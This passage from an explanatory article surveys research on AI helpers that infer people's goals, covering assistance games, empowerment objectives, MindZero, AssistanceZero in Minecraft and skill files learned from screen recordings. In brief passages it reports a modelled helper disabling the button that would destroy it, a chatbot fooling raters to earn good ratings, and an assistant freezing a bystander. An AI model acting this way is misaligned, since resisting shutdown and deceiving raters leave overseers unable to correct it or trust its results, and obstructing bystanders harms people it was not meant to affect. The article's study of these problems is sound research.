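| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The first two rows show no significant difference between the objectives. When the assistant could move any box, however, inferring the goal was clearly worse for the bystander. When it had the power to freeze, the goal-inferring assistant repeatedly stopped the bystander from moving while the user was nearby. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

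In one layout, the assistant disempowers the bystander without actively harming it. The bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the assistant leaves it there because freeing it would not help the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box by accident. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing.

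One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. With several bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each one can take, which is often unrealistic.

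There is less evidence from outside such grids. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of conversations with AI assistants, found that the assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower their users. It suggests that training assistants to satisfy users in the short term may contribute to this. The study leaves open how people might disempower each other through an assistant.

Adding up everyone's empowerment also has the drawback that a large gain for one person can outweigh a serious loss for another. Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that limits this:

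combined power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of each person)

The number ξ sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power. Suppose four people have 1 bit of power each, enough to choose between two options. If ξ is 2, no gain for three of them, however large, can make up for the fourth losing that choice.

So far the proposal rests on mathematical analysis of very simple situations, and it predicts some unwelcome behaviour. In one model, a person can press one button to pause the helper and another to destroy it. The helper usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destroying the helper would permanently remove the power its help gives the person.

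## What changes when the person knows the helper is watching?

Most of the methods so far interpret a person's actions as if nobody else were there. That is reasonable when the person doesn't know about the helper or ignores it. But if the woman setting the table notices the robot and wants its help, she might carry four plates from the cupboard in one heavy stack, so that the robot sees straight away that she expects four people. Two lighter trips might be easier for her, but after the first one the robot would still be unsure how many people are coming.

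### The assistance game

This is an assistance game, where only the person starts out knowing the shared goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, define it with eight parts:

M = ⟨S, A_H, A_R, P, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

| Symbol | Meaning | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible situations | Every arrangement of plates, forks and glasses |
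| A_H, A_R | The actions open to the person and to the helper | Fetch, put down, wait |
| P | The probability of each next situation, given the current one and both actions | A plate nearly always reaches the table in one piece |
| Θ | The possible goals, of which θ is the actual one | Dinner for two, dinner for four |
| R | The reward that both receive at each step | A point for each item in its proper place |
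| P₀ | The probability of each starting situation and goal | Dinner for two is more common |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | An early finish is worth more than a late one |

At the start, chance picks a situation and a goal according to P₀. The person sees both, while the helper sees only the situation. At each step both act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The best pair of policies, π_H for the person and π_R for the helper, is the one with the highest value of

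J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γᵗ × R(sₜ, aₜ, uₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the person's action and uₜ is the helper's. The sum runs over all steps, and E is the average over everything left to chance, including the goal. The person's policy can depend on θ, but the helper's can depend only on what it has seen.

The formula contains no separate reward for teaching or learning. Both happen because the helper can earn more reward once it knows the goal, and the person shares that reward. In Fern and colleagues' earlier model, the user is unaware of the assistant and so has no reason to teach it.

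### When a slightly worse action is the better choice

In an assistance game, the person's action both changes the situation and gives evidence about her goal. The action that gets the most done is sometimes poor evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She first makes two items, in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

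Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples. The table shows what happens when a robot is watching.

| She makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If the robot assumes that she makes what she likes best, it can infer from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. The average of those values is 0.25, a strong preference for staples, so it makes 90 of them. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she values the two about equally. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

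For any θ, one of each gives a total of 1 + 50 = 51. Two staples give 92 × (1 − θ), and two paperclips give 92 × θ. So one of each is her best choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Without the robot, she would choose it only if θ were exactly 0.5.

Teaching is still worthwhile for her even though the robot in this example doesn't expect it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that people who design robots to learn from demonstrations should expect experienced users to depart from the most efficient way of doing the task.

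In another test, a simulated person steered a robot around a grid where some areas earned more reward than others, and then the robot continued alone. In one example, the efficient demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teaching demonstration visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot estimated the rewards more accurately and learned a better policy from teaching demonstrations than from efficient ones.

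Teaching worked best when the robot assumed the person was moderately reliable. Many reward functions fit the path she takes, and if the robot expects perfect behaviour, she has no way to show which one she has in mind.

### Pedagogic people and pragmatic helpers

An action is *pedagogic* if the person chooses it partly for what the helper will learn from it. A helper is *pragmatic* if it assumes that the person chose her actions this way, and *literal* if it assumes that she was thinking only of the task. People often interpret speech pragmatically. If a friend says she ate some of the biscuits, we assume that she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all".

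Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built both ideas into the softmax model. Leaving out the helper's own move, their version is:

P(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a, θ))

The new symbol b is the helper's current belief, the probability it assigns to each goal. Q now accounts for how the helper will respond after updating that belief, so an action is worth more if it points the helper to the right goal. The person in this model teaches only as far as it helps with the task.

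This makes the calculation circular. The helper's conclusion from an action depends on why the person took it, which depends on what she expects the helper to conclude. Fisac and colleagues avoid an endless chain of guesses about guesses by looking for an equilibrium, in which the way she chooses actions and the way the helper interprets them are consistent with each other.

In one example, a person in a kitchen wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Salad also needs spinach, and soup needs the tomatoes to be puréed, which only the robot can do. On her second turn, the person waits. The literal robot still believes she wants salad. The pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that she would have added the spinach by now if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

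Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often a person and robot would cook the right dish out of four.

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot, person who doesn't teach | Pragmatic robot, person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

A somewhat unreliable person who teaches (β = 5) does better here than a perfectly reliable one who doesn't. However, the person in these calculations behaves exactly as the pragmatic robot assumes. A real cook might wait because her phone rang, and a robot that took the pause as a hint could start making the wrong dish.

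Literal helpers are safer when the helper may be wrong about whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared reward, a literal helper and a person who teaches do at least as well as a pragmatic helper and a person who doesn't. A literal helper is the best possible partner for someone who thinks only of the task, so replacing it with a pragmatic one cannot raise the pair's score. If that person instead starts teaching the literal helper, she chooses actions to suit it, so the pair's score cannot fall.

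In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) still prefer pragmatic helpers because these helpers respond more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the outcome.

Even when the person and the helper both know that the person is signalling, they may disagree about what the signals mean. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or red button to ask for a blue or red object. The obvious code is that each button requests the object of the same colour, but the opposite code would work just as well if both used it. If they used different codes, the helper would bring the wrong object every time. People usually settle on the code that seems most natural, and a helper would need to find the same codes natural.

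### Why not learn the goal first and help afterwards?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses a simpler design, in which one part works out the reward function and another acts on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argued that a helper should do both at once. Shah explained the reasons on the podcast TalkRL.

Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office, and it can't contact her. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies use the same crust, so the robot can make the crust, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A system that has to finish learning before it starts acting can't make this plan, because the plan depends on an answer it will get only later.

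Combining learning and planning also leads to better questions. A robot designed only to learn Alice's preferences might ask what colour she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. It would learn something about her reward function from her answers, but they wouldn't change anything it is likely to do. A robot that plans while it learns can put off such questions until the answers would affect its actions.

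The robot can also help with a task while it is still watching. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl. The two-part system would watch her bake this pie and help only with the next one. Shah and colleagues considered having it alternate between ten steps of learning and ten of acting, but this doesn't solve the problem because neither part takes the other into account when planning.

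Companies commonly train chatbots by having people rate their answers, and a chatbot can earn a good rating by fooling the rater. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that fooling the person would gain the chatbot nothing in an assistance game, because its reward depends on what the person really wants.

These arguments assume that the helper plays the game perfectly, as Shah says of his own paper. The argument about fooling raters also assumes that training uses the true reward. This is possible in Minecraft because the simulator has a copy of the finished house. If the helper worked with real people, someone would have to judge the results, and the helper might learn to fool them too.

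### Why the best policies are hard to compute

To plan the pie, the robot has to predict how its own knowledge will change. Its plan must cover every combination of kitchen situation and possible belief about the filling. Even with only two possible goals, the probability it assigns to one of them could be any number from 0 to 1, so there are infinitely many beliefs to plan for.

A problem in which a single agent plans without seeing everything that matters is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any assistance game can be turned into a POMDP in which the number of hidden states is the number of situations multiplied by the number of goals. Their proof also shows that the helper can act as well as possible using only its current belief and the current situation, without remembering everything that has happened.

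This makes the game much easier than the general problem of two partners who each have private information. It is still very hard, because solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, like the problem Fern and colleagues faced. With nearly ten million ways to lay a table, the helper would have that many hidden states for each arrangement of the dishes. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft helper, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses to consider, relies on approximations.

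The conversion also assumes that the person and the helper can agree on both policies before the person learns her goal. A robot's manufacturer can set the robot's policy but has no such control over the owner's.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of games where the best policies are easy to compute. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The person adds one block, and then the robot adds the last. One shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top. Someone who wants the second shape could start with either block, so she loses nothing by starting with the one on top. The robot can then take a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the first shape.

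Their method reaches this code as follows:

1. Assume a person who ignores the robot.
2. Work out how a literal robot would respond to her.
3. Work out what a person who foresees those responses would do.
4. Give the real robot the best response to that person.

One proof shows that if every goal ends up with its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward, no other pair of policies can do better and further rounds of reasoning are unnecessary. The computation then grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions available to each player. But the proof assumes that both players always choose the best action, and it doesn't cover the paperclip game, where signalling slightly reduces the reward.

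### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

In July 2026, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, asked whether a person and an assistant could learn good policies by playing together repeatedly. They play T rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The person sees what she wants this time and acts.
2. The assistant sees her action, but not what she wants, and responds.
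3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

What the person wants may change from round to round, and only what she and the assistant have learned carries over. The assistant's policy therefore has one response for each action she can take, and she picks the action whose response suits her best in that round. The two have to learn which responses the assistant should offer and which action gets her the one she wants.

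The researchers measure success by *assistance regret*:

regret = α × (total reward of the best pair of policies) − (total reward actually earned)

The best pair here is the one that, in hindsight, would have earned the most if the players had stuck to it in every round. The players aim for a fraction α of its reward. For α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for both players whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). This is slower than T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

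The person's algorithm uses what she has wanted so far to compute a good pair of policies, one for her and one for the assistant, and then follows hers. It is designed to change its plan rarely. The assistant keeps a separate record for each of her actions and learns by trial and error which response earns the most reward. It must also adapt quickly, because a response that worked under her old plan may fail under the new one.

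The regret grows more slowly, roughly as T^(1/2), if the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance. When her plan changes, she uses a series of actions to spell out the assistant's new policy, so it doesn't have to find the policy by trial and error. Halving the average regret per round takes about four times as many rounds with the code and sixteen times as many without it.

The figure is 63% because the best menu is hard to find. If there are ten things the person might want and each player has five possible actions, there are about 30 billion pairs of policies. The algorithm can avoid checking them all because each item adds less to a longer menu than it would to a shorter one. For problems with diminishing returns like these, fast methods can guarantee at least 63% of the best result.

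Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game unless RP = NP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and RP is a class of problems that a program can solve quickly using random choices. Most computer scientists think the two are different. An algorithm could still do better in particular games, since the proof concerns the hardest ones.

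### What the guarantee means for a real user

The guarantee allows an assistant to make the result worse. If a woman could achieve 70% of the best joint reward on her own, an assistant that brought the pair down to 63% would still satisfy it.

The guarantee may also take a very long time to apply. The limit on regret grows with the number of available actions, and the proof leaves one constant unspecified. If that constant is 1 and each player has five actions, the formula guarantees nothing until about 2 trillion rounds, or about 260 million with the shared code. The players may well learn much faster, and the researchers say the formula's dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic.

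The person also has to follow a learning algorithm. The assistant can use fairly general methods and needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. The person has to keep track of everything she has wanted, compute a plan for both of them, and stick to her half even while the assistant is still getting its half wrong. Real people don't choose their actions this way, and the theorem doesn't cover someone who does what seems sensible at the time.

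The assistant must also see the reward after every round, so like the helper in the grid world with the wall, it would need constant feedback from a real person. And although the person's wants can change, they can't depend on earlier rounds. This rules out some ordinary cases, because if the assistant has just brought her a coffee, she probably won't want another. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on what the players can learn when her wants can depend on what has already happened.

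Finally, all these games assume that the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption by simulating people who choose repeatedly between options, like gamblers at a row of slot machines, and are still learning which is best. A helper that correctly modelled how they learn improved results for most of them, but one that assumed they already knew the best option and made only occasional mistakes could leave them worse off than having no helper.

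## How much do these helpers speed people up?

To find out how much a helper is worth, researchers compare how long people take with and without one. The usual measure is *speedup*:

speedup = (time alone / time with the helper) − 1

Time here usually means steps in a simulation, where one step might be opening a cupboard or walking a metre. If a woman takes 60 steps to set a table alone and 50 with a robot's help, the speedup is 0.2, or 20%, although she saves ten steps out of 60, or about 17%. A speedup of 100% means the task takes half as long, and a negative speedup means it takes longer with the helper than without.

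### Helping around a simulated home

The helper in *Watch-And-Help* turns the demonstration it watches into a list of what the goal requires, such as two plates and two forks on the dinner table. On ordinary tasks, 85% of the listed items were part of the real goal, and the list covered 96% of that goal. In a new home, the helper repeatedly picks an item from the list and plans how to achieve it.

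When the researchers gave a capable helper a random goal instead, it often undid what the other agent had just done, and the two conflicted in 40% of the trials. A helper that acted at random did less damage. It sometimes even saved time by opening cupboards, which let the other agent see inside.

Speedup alone can also hide failures. In a harder test that combined several activities, the helper inferred the simulated agent's goals less accurately and achieved a speedup of 21%. But the agent completed 88.6% of its tasks with the helper, compared with 95.4% alone.

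Twelve people then took the place of the simulated agent in 90 trials, choosing actions from an on-screen menu. The three helpers tested ranked in the same order as in simulation, but people coped better than the simulated agent with the helper that had a random goal. In one case, this helper kept moving a wine glass to the dishwasher when it belonged on the table. The simulated agent moved it back again and again, while a human player left the glass until everything else was done.

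Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, removed the demonstration, so the helper had to work out the goal while the task was under way. There were 661 possible goals. A neural network suggests 20 at a time, and inverse planning discards those that don't fit what the person does next. The helper then scores each small job it could do:

value = w₁ × p × (steps saved) − w₂ × (helper's steps) − w₃ × (extra disorder)

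Here p is the share of the remaining guesses in which the job is useful, and the three weights w are fixed in advance. If the helper is sure that someone needs two plates but unsure which table they are for, it can hand over the plates and let the person put them down. The disorder term gives it a reason to put back a fork that turns out not to be needed. Without this term, the helper made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

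This helper was faster than every other helper that had to guess the goal, including one based on empowerment. A helper that knew the goal from the start achieved a 129% speedup, which shows how much guessing early and correctly could help.

Puig and colleagues also tested their helper with ten people and found no significant difference from its performance in simulation. However, the 40 trials covered ten tasks under four conditions (alone or with one of three helpers), an average of one trial per combination. The test could therefore have detected only a large difference.

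### Learning to explain what people do

The small language model in *MindZero*, which writes out several goals with a probability q for each, faced an online household test based on the same benchmark. During training, it receives this reward:

reward = Σ q × log(P(actions | g) × P(g)) − Σ q × log q

The first sum is high when the model gives more probability to goals that are plausible and would explain what the person did. The second part is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads them over several goals.

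Suppose there are two candidate goals, and multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.3 for one and 0.1 for the other. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities are 75% and 25%. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities gets a reward of −0.92, the highest possible. Putting all the probability on the likelier goal gets −1.20, and splitting it evenly gets −1.06. The reward therefore trains the model to output the probabilities given by Bayes' rule without doing the calculation each time.

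Nobody has to label the recordings with the person's real goal. For the household tasks, the researchers needed only 20 simulated episodes. A larger language model judged how plausible each goal was and how well it explained the actions. The researchers then tested the helper on 16 new episodes.

| What guesses the goal | Speedup in simulated homes |
|---|---|
| Random choice | −2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, the small model before training | 2.3% |
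| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| MindZero, trained from Qwen3-4B | 19.1% |
| MindZero with only one guess at a time | 10.3% |
| MindZero without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Removing the entropy term does even more harm than keeping only one guess. In the example above, the model would then score highest by assigning all the probability to the likelier goal, so it would learn to be overconfident.

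The other test was a grid world in which a simulated person brings two of eight coloured objects together. MindZero achieved speedups of 23.0% and 24.5% with two small models, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash achieved none. Their guesses kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and the task ended before it had picked anything up. A helper that acts on every new guess can therefore be useless even if some guesses are right.

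But the comparison was uneven. MindZero's instructions included a hint that the large models didn't get: the person always collects the nearer object first. The researchers also ran the large models without extended reasoning, because the helper has to respond in real time.

For the trial with real users, 12 students at Johns Hopkins University did household tasks on a computer, alone or with a helper. The average speedup was 2.6% with the untrained small model, 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. These are the results for each task:

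| Steps alone | Steps with MindZero | Speedup with untrained model | Speedup with MindZero | Speedup with Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 51 | 24% | 38% | 38% |
| 47 | 44 | −19% | 8% | 22% |
| 47 | 41 | 9% | 15% | 8% |
| 114 | 97 | −4% | 18% | 26% |

The averages are less certain than they look because they come from only four tasks. MindZero's published standard error of 6.3 percentage points matches a calculation that treats those tasks as the sample, which puts the 95% confidence interval for its speedup at about zero to 40%. Still, the results fit those from simulation, and MindZero did better than the untrained model on every task. The results also suggest that special training isn't essential, since Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without it. MindZero's main advantage is that its model is small enough to run cheaply on a local machine.

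### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues set up an assistance game in Minecraft with far more possible goals. The player sees a transparent plan of a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, but the helper doesn't. There are ten block types, counting air, and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The player and helper share a score, which goes up by one when either correctly places or removes a block and down by one for each mistake.

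The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. The helper easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan, but learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. Placing a block that has a 30% chance of being right changes the score by 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while doing nothing leaves it unchanged. Most of the helper's guesses are wrong early in training, so the clearest thing it can learn is to stop building.

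PPO would do better if it learned to predict the house, but it has to learn to predict and to act at the same time from a very noisy score. The score also depends on what the player does, which the helper can influence only indirectly. Even after several changes, including a bonus for correct blocks and a reward for the helper's own actions alone (which the researchers warn could be dangerous), PPO built only 7% of the house.

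AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AssistanceZero's network takes in everything that has happened so far and has four outputs:

- The *policy* output gives a probability for each action the helper could take next.
- The *value* output estimates how much reward is still to come.
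- The *goal* output gives the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house.
- The *human action* output predicts what the player will do next.

AlphaZero needs only a policy and a value, because the rules of chess determine what each move does and who has won. In Minecraft, the result of the helper's move also depends on the player's next action and on a plan that the helper can't see.

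The goal output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ houses manageable by giving ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions, or 11,000 numbers, rather than listing every house. This loses some information. For example, it can't directly express that a wall will be either all stone or all wood. But once the player has placed a few stone blocks, the network can update its predictions for the rest of the wall.

Before acting, the helper explores possible futures with a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*:

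1. Pick one of the helper's actions to try. The search favours actions that have scored well so far, that the policy output recommends, or that it has rarely tried.
2. Draw a likely response by the player from the human action output.
3. Work out what the building would look like, and use the goal output to estimate the reward. If a block has an 80% chance of being right, placing it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
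4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it hasn't explored, and use the value output to estimate what would follow.
5. Update the scores of the actions that led there, and start again.

The helper then favours the action that the search tried most often. During training, the network learns to predict the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the real plan of the house and what the player did. After training, the helper did just as well without the search, using only the network's policy output, so the search mattered mostly for training.

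The helper also had to train with a simulated human player, and the choice of player made a large difference. The researchers recorded five people building 18 houses and compared several artificial players with them. Two players that had learned only to maximize the score finished at least 96% of a house within five minutes, compared with 42% for real people. Helpers trained with these unrealistically good players performed worst. The best of the players that only imitated people were too slow, finishing 71% of a house in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for real people. The researchers chose a player that combines imitation with planning and builds at about the human pace.

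With this simulated player, they compared AssistanceZero with a helper trained to imitate a human assistant.

| | Player's actions | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 245 | – |
| With the imitator | 241 | 3% |
| With AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

AssistanceZero saved the player 27% of their actions, while the imitator saved less than 2%. The imitator had first learned to predict what builders do next, but it learned how a human assistant behaves from recordings of only nine houses. An imitator with thousands of recordings might do much better, so this result isn't strong evidence against imitation in general.

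Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in varying order. They weren't told anything about the assistants, and none of the assistants could see the plan. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitator's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The action counts cover only placing and breaking blocks, so they leave out any time people spent watching the helper or checking its work.

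### Newer trials with alerts and real robots

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (November 2026) reports a much larger trial of an assistant that only gives alerts. It has a limit on how much it can say, so it leaves people to work out part of the message themselves. Across 114 participants and 7,763 critical problems, people acted correctly 85.8% of the time with this assistant and 78.5% of the time in the comparison condition.

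Nearly all the benefit came when people knew little about the problems beforehand. In those trials, the figures work out at 86.0% with the assistant and 74.5% in the comparison condition. When people already knew about most of the problems, the difference was only about 3 points and not statistically significant. With the household and Minecraft helpers, by contrast, the person knows the goal and the helper doesn't, so the helper can save labour but provide little useful information.

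*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) measured how long people spent steering a physical robot by remote control. A new method that infers what the user wants and helps with the steering reduced this time. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred it to the alternatives, and the other preferred to steer without help. Participants complained that one older method often resisted their inputs, and eight of the 12 ranked it last, below having no assistance. They also complained that another older method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

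### How much do the results prove?

The table sets the main trials side by side.

| Trial | Real participants | Kind of help | Main result in simulation | Main result with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch-And-Help* | 12 | Household tasks, after a demonstration | 21% speedup on harder tasks, but fewer completed | Same ranking of helpers |
| Puig and colleagues | 10 | Household tasks, no demonstration | Faster than all other helpers that had to guess | Same ranking of helpers |
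| *MindZero* | 12 | Household tasks, no demonstration | 19.1% speedup | 19.7% speedup |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | Building houses | 27% fewer actions | Significantly fewer actions, rated 3.1 out of 5 |
| *Must AI Spell It Out?* | 114 | Alerts | – | 85.8% of problems handled correctly, against 78.5% |
| *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* | 12 | Steering a robot | – | Less time steering, preferred by 11 of 12 |

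These results measure different things, so averaging them would be wrong. They make it likely that a helper can save people some work in short, well-defined tasks, but the size of the benefit is much less certain because most of the trials involved 16 or fewer people.

Many of the results also depend on simulated users. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones working with an assistant. The simulated users spoke and responded far more often than the real ones, who mostly worked in silence. Corrections to the assistant made up 21.4% of real users' remarks, compared with 17.1% of simulated users' remarks. An assistant that learned to rely on frequent comments could struggle with a user who says nothing.

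Using a more powerful language model to play the user doesn't necessarily solve this. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants with simulated users of different sizes. Larger models produced better assistants if they had first learned from real people's messages, but brought no significant improvement if they were just told to play a user. This fits the Minecraft results, where the most useful simulated player also drew on human recordings.

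The tasks were also unusually favourable to helpers. In the household trials, people had a clear goal that didn't change, and in *Watch-And-Help* they were also told to finish as fast as possible. Someone cooking at home might change the menu halfway through or not care about saving a few steps. The simulations also let the helper act as quickly as the person. A real robot that takes a minute to pick up a plate might not save any time, even if it guesses the person's goal correctly.

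Better helpers, however, might achieve much more than these trials show. A helper that knew the goal gave a 129% speedup, while MindZero gave 19%, although the comparison is rough because the tasks were different. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) points out that helpers of this kind assist only with the current task, and only once they are fairly sure of the goal. If many goals are possible, little of the task may be left by then. These helpers also ignore habits. A robot that knew someone has coffee at eight every morning could start making it before the person did anything.

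### When less help is better

Judging a helper only by speedup rewards it for doing as much as possible, even if people would rather do some of the work themselves. *Smart Help* (2024) describes a helper for people with different abilities that takes this preference into account. In one example, a person can't open a microwave. An ordinary helper opens it and then switches it off too, while the paper's helper opens the door and leaves the rest to the person. A comparison helper based on a language model finished tasks faster but did worse on the other measures.

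*MindHelper* (2026) applies a similar principle to information. When its robot notices that someone has a false belief, it stays silent unless the mistake is stopping them from finishing the task. For example, if someone is wrong about where the cups are, the robot would correct them only if they needed a cup for the task.

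## Where do AI systems already learn by watching people work?

Researchers have tested most of the helpers described so far only in simulations and laboratories. Commercial AI systems already learn by watching people work on office computers, but they are more like apprentices than helpers, because the AI agent watches a person do a task and later does it alone.

### From a screen recording to a skill file

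An agent that can click and type may still lack information about how a particular office works. In an example from *Work2Skill* (2026), a user asks an agent to submit a reimbursement claim without saying which internal website to use, which receipts to attach or what to check before submitting. A colleague could show the agent all of this in a couple of minutes.

The system in the paper turns such a demonstration into a *skill file*, a set of written instructions that an agent saves and reuses. It first records:

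- a video of the screen, with still images from important moments
- mouse and keyboard activity, grouped into actions such as clicks, drags and shortcuts
- the names of buttons and menus, where the software makes them available to screen readers and similar tools.

The names allow the record of a click to include a label for what someone clicked, such as "push button - Calendar", as well as the click's position.

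A language model then writes the skill file. It has a written description of the task, so it doesn't have to infer the goal as the household helpers did. It looks at images from the beginning, end and critical moments of the video, and goes back to the video if something is unclear, such as what changed after a click.

The model's instructions explain how to separate the rules of a workflow from the details of one occasion. Suppose the recording shows someone booking a left-side seat on a Friday evening flight to New York. The skill file should keep the steps for finding a flight and choosing a seat, but take the destination, day and side from each new request. It should also keep any formulas, limits and required order of steps, and leave out screen positions and accidental clicks. The agent shouldn't copy a settings change that the task didn't call for.

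The model also has to include completion checks, which are visible signs that a step worked. If a form can look saved when it isn't, the skill file should include a step to reopen the page and confirm the save.

In one test, an agent had to book a restaurant table for ten, deal with three fallback restaurants before confirming, and save two favourites. With guidance from either of two earlier methods, it made the booking but left much of the rest incomplete, scoring 55 out of 100. It scored 100 with the new skill file, which included steps for rechecking details that might reset and for confirming only after dealing with the fallbacks.

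Before accepting a skill file, the system checks its format and whether the model has reread it. It does not test the instructions, so a demonstrator's errors and shortcuts can end up in the file.

### How much do the recordings help?

The researchers kept 350 successful demonstrations, about 8.5 hours of work. Of these, 64 cover personal and office tasks from a test called MyPCBench, and 286 cover more general computer tasks from OSWorld-Verified. Four AI models then tried the same tasks with and without skill files. The table gives their average scores out of 100.

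| Model | MyPCBench, no skill | MyPCBench, with skill | OSWorld-Verified, no skill | OSWorld-Verified, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 32.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.5 | 33.4 |

The gains range from 4.67 to 10.54 points on MyPCBench and from 3.11 to 7.50 points on OSWorld-Verified. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. GPT-5.5 fully completed 48% of the MyPCBench tasks with skill files and 23% without them.

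A plain list of the demonstrator's actions was much less useful. On OSWorld-Verified, all four models scored slightly lower with such a list than with no guidance. The lists were only part of an older system's output, so this isn't a full test of that system. But the result suggests that the rules and checks in a skill file matter more than the recorded actions.

In these tests, each agent repeated the exact task that a person had demonstrated, so the researchers also changed the details of the 64 MyPCBench tasks. For example, a task that asked for the three largest positions in a portfolio was changed to ask for the two smallest. The original skill files still raised scores by 3.9 to 8.6 points. Every new version used the same application as the original task, so the results don't show whether a skill would carry over to different software.

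An agent can also benefit from copying another agent's skill files. Qwen3.5-9B scored 36.7 on MyPCBench with files written by GPT-5.5, compared with 34.1 with its own.

Detailed input logs are among the most useful kinds of evidence and also among the most sensitive, because they can include what someone typed. When the researchers withheld these logs, GPT-5.5 fully completed 27% of the MyPCBench tasks instead of 48%. The recorder's option to save every keystroke is off by default, but a company that wants better skills has a reason to turn it on.

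### Recording yourself to teach an assistant

Anthropic released a feature of this kind for its assistant Claude in July 2026. In *Forget prompts* (2026), Sood suggests using it for recurring jobs such as organizing invoices or preparing a weekly sales report. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes the process:

1. The user starts a recording and does the task as usual, for up to about ten minutes. Claude receives the screen, clicks and typing, and the user's voice if the microphone is on.
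2. The user either sends the recording to Claude or discards it.
3. Claude proposes a skill, which the user can read before saving or dismissing it.

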